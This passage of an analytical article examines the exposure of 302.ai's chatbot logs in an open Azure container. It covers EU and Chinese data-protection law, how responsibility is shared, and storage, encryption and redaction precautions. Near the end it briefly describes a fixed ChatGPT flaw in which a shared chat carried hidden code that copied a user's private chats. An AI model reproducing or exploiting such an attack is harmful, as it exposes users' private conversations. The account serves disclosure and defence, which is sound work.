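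The arrangement relies heavily on the processor. If 302.ai never wrote to the manufacturer, the 72-hour period may not have started. Cybernews withheld the manufacturer's name, so the manufacturer could hardly have learned of the breach from the news. It is not known whether anyone told it.

Article 9 bans processing some kinds of data, including data about a person's sex life, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice has read the article broadly, so it may cover even a delivery address, which doesn't look like this kind of data. In 2022 the court ruled that the article covers information from which someone can infer a person's sexual orientation (C-184/20). In 2024, in a case about a German pharmacy that sold through Amazon (C-21/23), it ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data even though the customer might be buying for someone else. By the same reasoning,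 the man's order is very probably data about his sex life.

The manufacturer would then most likely need his explicit consent, because Article 9 has no exception for carrying out a contract. Fines for violating Article 9 can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is twice the maximum for failures of security, contracts or notices.

### Whether exposure alone is a breach

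Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" it. The cause can be accidental, and the EDPB's guidelines call accidental disclosure a confidentiality breach.

Cybernews's researchers opened files that contained personal data and had no permission to do so. 302.ai therefore had a breach in the legal sense, even if nobody else accessed the container. A breach would be harder to establish if nobody at all had accessed it, since disclosure might require a recipient. But Article 4(2) describes disclosure as including "otherwise making available", which suggests that leaving the container open is enough.

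Evidence of theft matters more in the next step, judging the risk. The EDPB accepts that the risk can be low if data reaches a recipient whom the controller can trust to delete it, such as a supplier who gets a file by mistake. Researchers who reported the problem might qualify. 302.ai could use this argument if it had access logs showing no other visitors. Without logs, it would have to assume that others may have accessed the data. The guidelines advise companies to notify when in doubt and treat harm as likely when a breach involves data about health or sex life. On the published facts, both the authorities and the people in the sensitive logs should very probably have been notified.

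Compensation is less certain. The Bulgarian judgment allows a person to claim damages for a well-founded fear that someone will misuse their data. In January 2024, the court considered a case in which a shop had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and got it back within half an hour (C-687/21). It ruled that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough when nobody else has read the data. The Lyon man's situation falls between these cases. Researchers could read his message, if it was in the container, but he would have to show that he had good reason to fear that someone else would misuse it.

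### Which law applies to 302.ai

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company with no office in the EU if the company offers goods or services to people there. Having a website that Europeans can open is not enough, and 302.ai's English pages and dollar prices could be aimed at customers anywhere. Whether the GDPR protects the woman in Ghent therefore depends on facts that are not public, such as whether 302.ai advertised in Europe.

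The man's case is easier. According to the EDPB's Guidelines 3/2018, the GDPR also covers a processor outside the EU if its work relates to a controller's sales to people in the EU. If the manufacturer sells dolls in France, 302.ai is covered when it handles French customers' messages, even if it never sought European customers itself. The GDPR may therefore protect someone who has never heard of 302.ai better than someone who chose to use it.

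Which other laws apply to 302.ai depends on where it is registered, which is still unknown. There are signs that its team is Chinese, but the company could be registered elsewhere. Z.ai, for example, began in Beijing, but the data controller in its privacy policy is a company with an office in Singapore.

The location of users matters in its own right, however. China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) applies to anyone who handles personal information in China and, under Article 3, to foreign companies that provide products or services to people there. If 302.ai has many customers in China, the PIPL very likely covers much of what it does, wherever it is registered. The main duties are similar to those in the GDPR:

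| Subject | GDPR | PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever decides on purposes and means | Controller, Article 4 | Personal information handler, Article 73 |
| Whoever acts on their behalf | Processor, Article 28 | Entrusted party, Articles 21 and 59 |
| Security | Article 32 | Article 51 |
| Notice to the authorities | Within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | Immediately, Article 57 |
| Notice to the people affected | If the risk is high | Required, unless the company's measures effectively prevent harm |
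| Data on sex life | Named in Article 9 | Not named, but Article 28 covers data whose leak could easily harm a person's dignity |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of turnover | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, Article 66 |

Article 57 of the PIPL also applies when a leak may have occurred, so a company in China can't avoid the duty by arguing that perhaps nobody visited the container. Article 11 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI fits 302.ai's logs more closely, because it bans providers from illegally keeping prompts and usage records that can identify a user. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but these record how the network ran and don't have to include what customers wrote.

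If 302.ai is a Singaporean company, it must also notify Singapore's regulator within three days of concluding that a breach is serious enough to report.

### Do businesses share responsibility with AI developers?

Cybernews's researchers, quoted by Tech Times UK, argued that responsibility lies with "not only the primary AI companies, but also businesses that handle these agents". By primary AI companies they presumably meant developers such as OpenAI. The other businesses could be aggregators like 302.ai, firms like the manufacturer, or both. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

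1. People and businesses increasingly give AI systems sensitive information.
2. A company that passes this information on or stores it affects how likely it is to leak.
3. A company that creates such a risk for other people in the course of its business owes them reasonable care.
4. 302.ai and its business customers both made choices of this kind, 302.ai by storing conversations and the customers by sending them to 302.ai.
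5. Both therefore share responsibility with the model developers.

The researchers stated the first premise and the conclusion, and the steps between are the most natural way to connect them. The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, which few people would reject, since it is the usual reason for holding a removal firm responsible for the furniture in its van. The phrase "not only" is more doubtful because it implies that the developers are primarily responsible, but they had no control over the container and could not have closed it. They are responsible for their own copies of the conversations, and nothing suggests that those leaked.

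A manufacturer has a good defence against blame for the open container itself, because 302.ai promised in its *FAQ* not to keep chatbot data on its servers, and a customer can't inspect a supplier's storage. The decision to trust 302.ai is harder to defend. The promise was about 302.ai's ready-made chatbots, and the *302.AI Getting Started Guide* also told managers that they could "manage logs and statistics on usage data". That may have meant only totals and costs, but it should have prompted a careful buyer to ask. There had also been public warnings. After the WotNot leak, Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* (2024) pointed out that a chatbot supplier is another link between a business and its customers where customer data can leak.

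EU law treats this defence in much the same way. In two judgments in December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that authorities can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent violation (C-807/21), but that this can include what a processor did on its behalf (C-683/21). Under the second judgment, the controller can't be fined if the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way the controller can't reasonably have agreed to. If 302.ai secretly kept logs that it had promised not to keep, the manufacturer might well escape a fine for the leak. The manufacturer would still have needed an Article 28 contract, which a promise on a help page can't replace, and it would have had to find out which company it was dealing with before signing one.

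The second objection, that users volunteered the data by typing it in, is weak because sharing data for one purpose does not mean agreeing to let strangers read it. The man in Lyon, for example, gave his address so that a courier could find him. Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but a private message to a shop does not qualify. The objection is slightly stronger for the woman in Ghent, who chose 302.ai and could have left her address out of the draft, but 302.ai had told its users that their chats stayed in their own browsers. Someone who pastes a friend's medical letter into a chatbot owes the friend an apology, but the chatbot company still has the same duty to protect the letter.

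302.ai might also blame Microsoft, whose product lets a customer open a whole container with one setting. But new containers are private, so if this setting was the cause, someone on 302.ai's side had to change it. Microsoft must secure its own systems under Article 32, but Article 82(3) exempts a company from paying damages if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused them. The argument against Microsoft is strongest for older storage accounts, where a single change was enough to expose the files. Microsoft has since added a second barrier, which suggests that it thought the old default too risky. At most, this makes Microsoft slightly responsible and barely reduces 302.ai's responsibility.

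The researchers are right that responsibility is shared, but 302.ai has by far the largest share, because it owned the container and could have closed it or kept the conversations out of it. The manufacturer is responsible mainly for its choice of supplier and for what it did to check that supplier. The division matters less to the man in Lyon, because under Article 82(4) each company responsible for any part of the damage has to compensate the victim in full, and the companies then settle the shares among themselves. If the manufacturer broke its own duties, he could sue it for the full amount, even if it is the only company he knows.

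### No known legal action

By early December 2026, more than six weeks after Cybernews published its findings, no regulator had announced an investigation of 302.ai. No evidence had come to light of a lawsuit over the exposure, or of 302.ai or the manufacturer notifying the people affected.

This doesn't prove that the companies ignored their duties, because authorities rarely publish the notices they receive, and 302.ai may have written to its business customers privately. But it is also consistent with most victims not knowing that their data was exposed, and with a lawyer not knowing which company to sue.

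Customers in the EU have the right under Article 15 to ask a shop who has received their data, and they don't have to wait for a regulator to do so. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 (C-154/21) that the shop must normally name the actual recipients if the customer wants to know. Processors count as recipients, so the man in Lyon could ask the manufacturer whether 302.ai received his data. The manufacturer would normally have a month to answer.

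## Which precautions would have helped

If the container's access level exposed the files, 302.ai could have prevented the exposure with one free setting. Its customers could not close the container, but they could have sent 302.ai less personal information.

### Closing and dividing the storage

Azure's account-wide switch for anonymous access overrides every container's access level. Microsoft recommends turning it off in every account that doesn't specifically need public files. Tenable's *10.3.9 Ensure that 'Allow Blob Anonymous Access' is set to 'Disabled'*, an item from the Center for Internet Security's checklist for Azure, gives similar advice.

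The setting would break plain links to pictures in the account, including those on customers' websites, and 302.ai would have to replace them with signed links or deliver the files through its own server. It also makes careless changes harder. At the example firm with the "results" container, the programmer who opened it in March would have found the access menu disabled and would have had to ask an administrator. Microsoft advises companies to keep the number of such administrators small.

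The block doesn't protect against a leaked account key or an overly broad signed link. Requiring a login helps only if strangers can't get one. Chat & Ask AI stored its users' messages in Firebase, which by default makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, according to 404 Media.

Keeping public pictures and chat logs in separate accounts mainly takes a programmer's time to change where the server saves its logs. Separate accounts would very probably have kept 302.ai's conversations private, but they would not have protected people whose private photos or recordings were among the media.

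### Deleting logs on a schedule

An account's owner can have Azure delete files automatically. Microsoft's *lifecycle management overview* explains that a rule can cover a whole account, certain containers or only files whose names start with certain characters, such as "logs/". Azure charges nothing for the rules or the deletions, and a new rule can take up to 24 hours to start working.

Deleting old chats limits how many a stranger can copy from an open container. Suppose a service stores 1,000 chats a day. After two years without deletion, the container holds 730,000 chats. If the service deletes each chat after 30 days, the container holds 30,000, or 96 per cent fewer. After four years, it would hold 1.46 million without deletion and still 30,000 with it.

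A long exposure weakens the protection. If the container stays open for 90 days and the stranger comes back every few weeks, they can collect the original 30,000 chats and 90,000 new ones.

Some Azure accounts have soft delete, which keeps deleted files recoverable for a set period. *Lifecycle management policies that delete blobs* states that soft delete also applies to scheduled deletions, so with a seven-day period the service would still hold about 37,000 chats in some form. Azure can also count the days until deletion from the last time someone opened a file. That would be a bad choice for chat logs, because a stranger who read them would delay their deletion.

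A 30-day retention limit could have helped 302.ai a lot or not at all, depending on the age of its 144,000 logs, which is not public. If the logs had built up evenly over two years, about 5,900 would have remained. If they all came from the final month, the limit would have made no difference. Under such a limit, nobody can look up a conversation from six weeks ago, but that seems a small loss for most support chats. Unlike the account-wide block, deletion also limits the damage from a leaked key.

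### Encryption with a key for each customer

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing. Azure already encrypts the files on its disks, which protects them from someone who steals a disk. But it decrypts a file for anyone with permission to read it, and everyone has that permission in a public container.

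To protect the logs from strangers, 302.ai would have had to encrypt them on its own server before uploading them and keep the keys somewhere else. Cybernews would then have found 144,000 unreadable files and seen only their names, sizes and dates.

One key for all the logs would have achieved that. A separate key for each customer also limits the damage if a key leaks, since a thief with the furniture shop's key can't read the sex doll manufacturer's conversations. When a customer leaves, the aggregator can destroy that customer's key, which makes every copy of their logs unreadable, including copies in forgotten backups.

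Encrypting the logs requires the aggregator to run a system for storing keys, and if it loses a key, it loses the logs encrypted with that key. Encryption also makes it slower to search all customers' logs for a fault. It protects the logs only once the server has encrypted them, so an intruder on that server can still read requests as they arrive.

### Alerts and outside tests

An aggregator can automatically alert its security staff whenever someone changes an access level. Such alerts cost very little, and if a careless change opened 302.ai's container, one could have cut the exposure to hours.

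Alerting a colleague to the settings change might not have worked at the firm with the "results" container, which held only pictures when the programmer opened access to it. The colleague would probably have approved the change, and no second alert would have followed when the conversations arrived in June, because nobody changed a setting then.

A nightly test would have caught the problem. It would try to open one of the latest chat logs without a password and alert someone if it succeeded. Microsoft Azure's documentation also includes a short script that lists the access level of every container in an account. Neither check would find a leaked signed link, because the container's own setting would still be Private.

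### Supplier lists and contracts

A business can't assess a supplier it doesn't know about. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that security agencies from eight countries released in March 2026, tells organisations to identify their suppliers and subcontractors. They should also find out which AI vendors can access their data, how those vendors use it and whether any of it goes abroad.

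The furniture shop's list might include 302.ai, Microsoft, Anthropic and any intermediate supplier, with a note on what each one stores and for how long. Making it takes a few hours of emails, and somebody has to update it when a supplier changes. The list would not have closed the container, but the shop would have known that news about 302.ai concerned its own customers. A similar list would help a company that relies on Fireworks AI, whose November incident was the second it had disclosed, according to Ofonagoro.

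A buyer could ask 302.ai who owns it and where it is registered, and a refusal to answer would be a good reason to buy elsewhere. iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, wants company boards to treat foreign ownership and control of their AI providers as a cyber risk. A buyer can't assess that risk for 302.ai without knowing its owner and place of registration.

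The joint guidance also recommends putting security requirements in contracts and making suppliers report incidents when they discover them. The shop could require 302.ai to delete the text of each conversation within 30 days, hold its own suppliers to the same limit and report any exposure within 24 hours. A contract like this gives the supplier a reason to be careful and the customer a claim if it isn't. But 302.ai had already promised not to keep chatbot data, so another promise might have changed little. Small customers also have little bargaining power with a service that accepts payments of $5.

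### Removing personal details before sending

The shop can remove personal details from messages before they leave its server. A program replaces the buyer's address with "[address 1]" and the phone number with "[phone 1]", keeps the originals in the shop's own database and sends the rest to 302.ai. The model's reply gives "[address 1]" as the delivery address for a new table on Friday evening, and the program puts the real address back before the buyer sees the reply. Someone who found the log at 302.ai would learn that a house was empty until 6 pm, but would not have its address.

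This technique is called redaction. NSA describes a variant, data masking, which replaces real details with realistic fake ones.

Phone numbers and email addresses follow patterns that simple software can recognise. Names and street addresses are harder to detect and usually need a small language model, which should run on the shop's own server so that the details don't go to another company. Even a filter that catches 95 per cent of addresses would miss 500 in 10,000, and attached documents and photographs are harder to filter than text messages.

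Redaction would have been the most useful precaution for the sex doll manufacturer. A log about a late delivery is hard to use for blackmail if it doesn't contain the customer's name, address or phone number, even when it identifies the manufacturer.

Some governments go further and tell their staff not to enter such data at all. In a July 2026 guide, Hong Kong told officials to keep classified and personal data out of external AI platforms, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. A shop can't apply that rule to a support chatbot, because customers enter the data.

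### Buying directly or running a model in-house

If the manufacturer had bought its model directly from the developer, its customers' messages would not have been in 302.ai's container. But it would have had to manage its own account with each developer, and some developers don't accept customers in every country. Buying directly removes one place where data can leak, but the developer can still leak it, as DeepSeek's open database shows.

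A business that stays with an aggregator may be able to choose which inference providers receive its requests. OpenRouter by default allows providers that may store data, and the customer has to change the setting to "deny" to exclude them. Dragos recommends checking that such settings change where requests go.

A business can also run a model on its own computer with free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp, though Ollama also has a cloud mode that sends prompts to other servers. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, about as much as 115 years of light use at 302.ai's own estimate of $5 a month. For most teams, Dragos considers this worthwhile only for their most sensitive work. A business that runs its own model can still expose its chats by saving them in an open container.

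### Checks with planted secrets

Moore's method also works on a smaller scale. The shop could put a fake password or key in a test chat each week and watch for attempts to use it. The keys cost almost nothing. The security newsletter tl;dr sec lists a free tool that plants fake AWS keys in the systems programmers use to build software, though chats would need a different tool.

Planted secrets could have helped show whether anyone stole the data, though they would not have prevented the exposure and can't reveal an open container that nobody has read. If 302.ai had put a few fake keys among its logs, a login with one of them would have been strong evidence that a stranger had copied the files. If nobody used the keys, that would have been some evidence against theft by someone looking for passwords, but hardly any against theft by a blackmailer looking for addresses.

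### Confidential computing

Phala sells private inference, which relies on confidential computing. This technique uses special hardware to hide a prompt from the server's operator while a model processes it. The processor encrypts the memory a program is using, and the key never leaves the chip, so an operator who inspects that memory sees only scrambled data. The NSA recommends processing sensitive data in such protected areas, which it calls secure enclaves.

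If a company offered a model this way, the shop could use it through an aggregator as follows:

1. The shop's server asks the protected machine to identify its software. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the chip's maker built in.
2. The shop's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version it trusts.
3. It encrypts the buyer's message so that only this software can read it, and sends it through the aggregator.
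4. The software decrypts the message inside the protected area, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the shop.

302.ai forwards a message it can't read, so any copy in its logs would be unreadable too. This works only if the shop does the encrypting. If the shop sends ordinary text, 302.ai could save it before forwarding it to a protected machine.

The hardware protects the conversation only while it is in the machine's protected memory. If the software writes the conversation to a file somewhere else, the chip can't control who opens it. In a public container, anyone could read the file unless the software had encrypted it first. The shop can check beforehand whether the software saves prompts, but only if its code is public and somebody at the shop understands it. The hardware also doesn't help against an attacker who takes over the software inside, as happened at Phala.

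Confidential computing would have helped at 302.ai only if requests had been encrypted all the way from the customer to the model. Customers would have had to change their software and choose from the few models that support such encryption.

### What one person can do

The simplest precaution is to leave out details that the chatbot doesn't need. The man in Lyon could give the manufacturer's chatbot his order number and let the shop look up his address. The woman in Ghent could write "[my address]" in the draft to her landlord and fill it in on her own computer. Passwords and private links don't belong in a prompt. Leaving details out is free and keeps them from every company that handles the message, though a long chat history can still identify someone who never gives a name.

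Deleting a chat removes it from the user's list. If the company stores chats, it should also delete its copy after some time, but copies held by other companies remain. 302.ai told users that their history was saved only in their browsers, so deleting it there would not have affected a log in the container. A shopper using a support chatbot may not have a delete button. In the EU, both the shopper and 302.ai's users can ask for erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR. The shop would then have to deal with the copies its processors hold, but a stranger who had already downloaded the log would still have it.

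InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026; roughly, "ChatGPT could have leaked private chats through one link") recommends deleting old shared links from the list in ChatGPT's settings. The article also describes a flaw that OpenAI fixed on 26 October, eight days after researchers at Parameter Labs reported it. An attacker could create a shared chat with hidden code that copied a logged-in user's private chats when the user opened it. The researchers tested this only on their own accounts. They advise opening unfamiliar links in a private browser window without logging in.

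### Three kinds of failure

For 302.ai, the best value would have come from keeping the logs in a separate account and deleting them after 30 days. Both measures cost little, and deletion would have limited the damage even if the separation had failed. 302.ai's customers would have gained most from redaction, which doesn't depend on any other company keeping its promises.

| Precaution | Open storage | Intruder at a provider | Dishonest reseller |
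|---|---|---|---|
| Account-wide block on public access | Prevents it, except through leaked links or keys | No help | No help |
| Separate accounts for media and logs | Protects the logs if only the media account opens | Little help | No help |
| Deletion after 30 days | Leaves only recent chats | Limits stored chats, not live requests | No help, since the reseller can keep a copy |
| Encryption with a key per customer | Makes the logs unreadable | Protects stored logs if the keys are safe | No help |
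| Alerts and nightly tests | Shorten the exposure | No help | No help |
| Supplier list | Shows whose customers are affected | Shows whose customers are affected | Helps only if the reseller is on it |
| Contract terms | Encourage care and prompt notice | Encourage care and prompt notice | Little help |
| Redaction, or leaving details out | Greatly reduces the harm | Greatly reduces the harm | Greatly reduces the harm |
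| Buying directly from the developer | Removes the aggregator's copy, not the developer's | Leaves fewer companies to break into | Avoids the reseller |
| Planted secrets | Reveal a theft only if the thief uses them | Can reveal the theft | Can reveal the reading |
| Confidential computing | No help if the software saves readable logs | Helps unless the intruder controls the software inside | Helps if the customer encrypts the prompt |
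| Deleting a chat | Helps only if it reaches the stored copy in time | Helps only with stored copies | No help |
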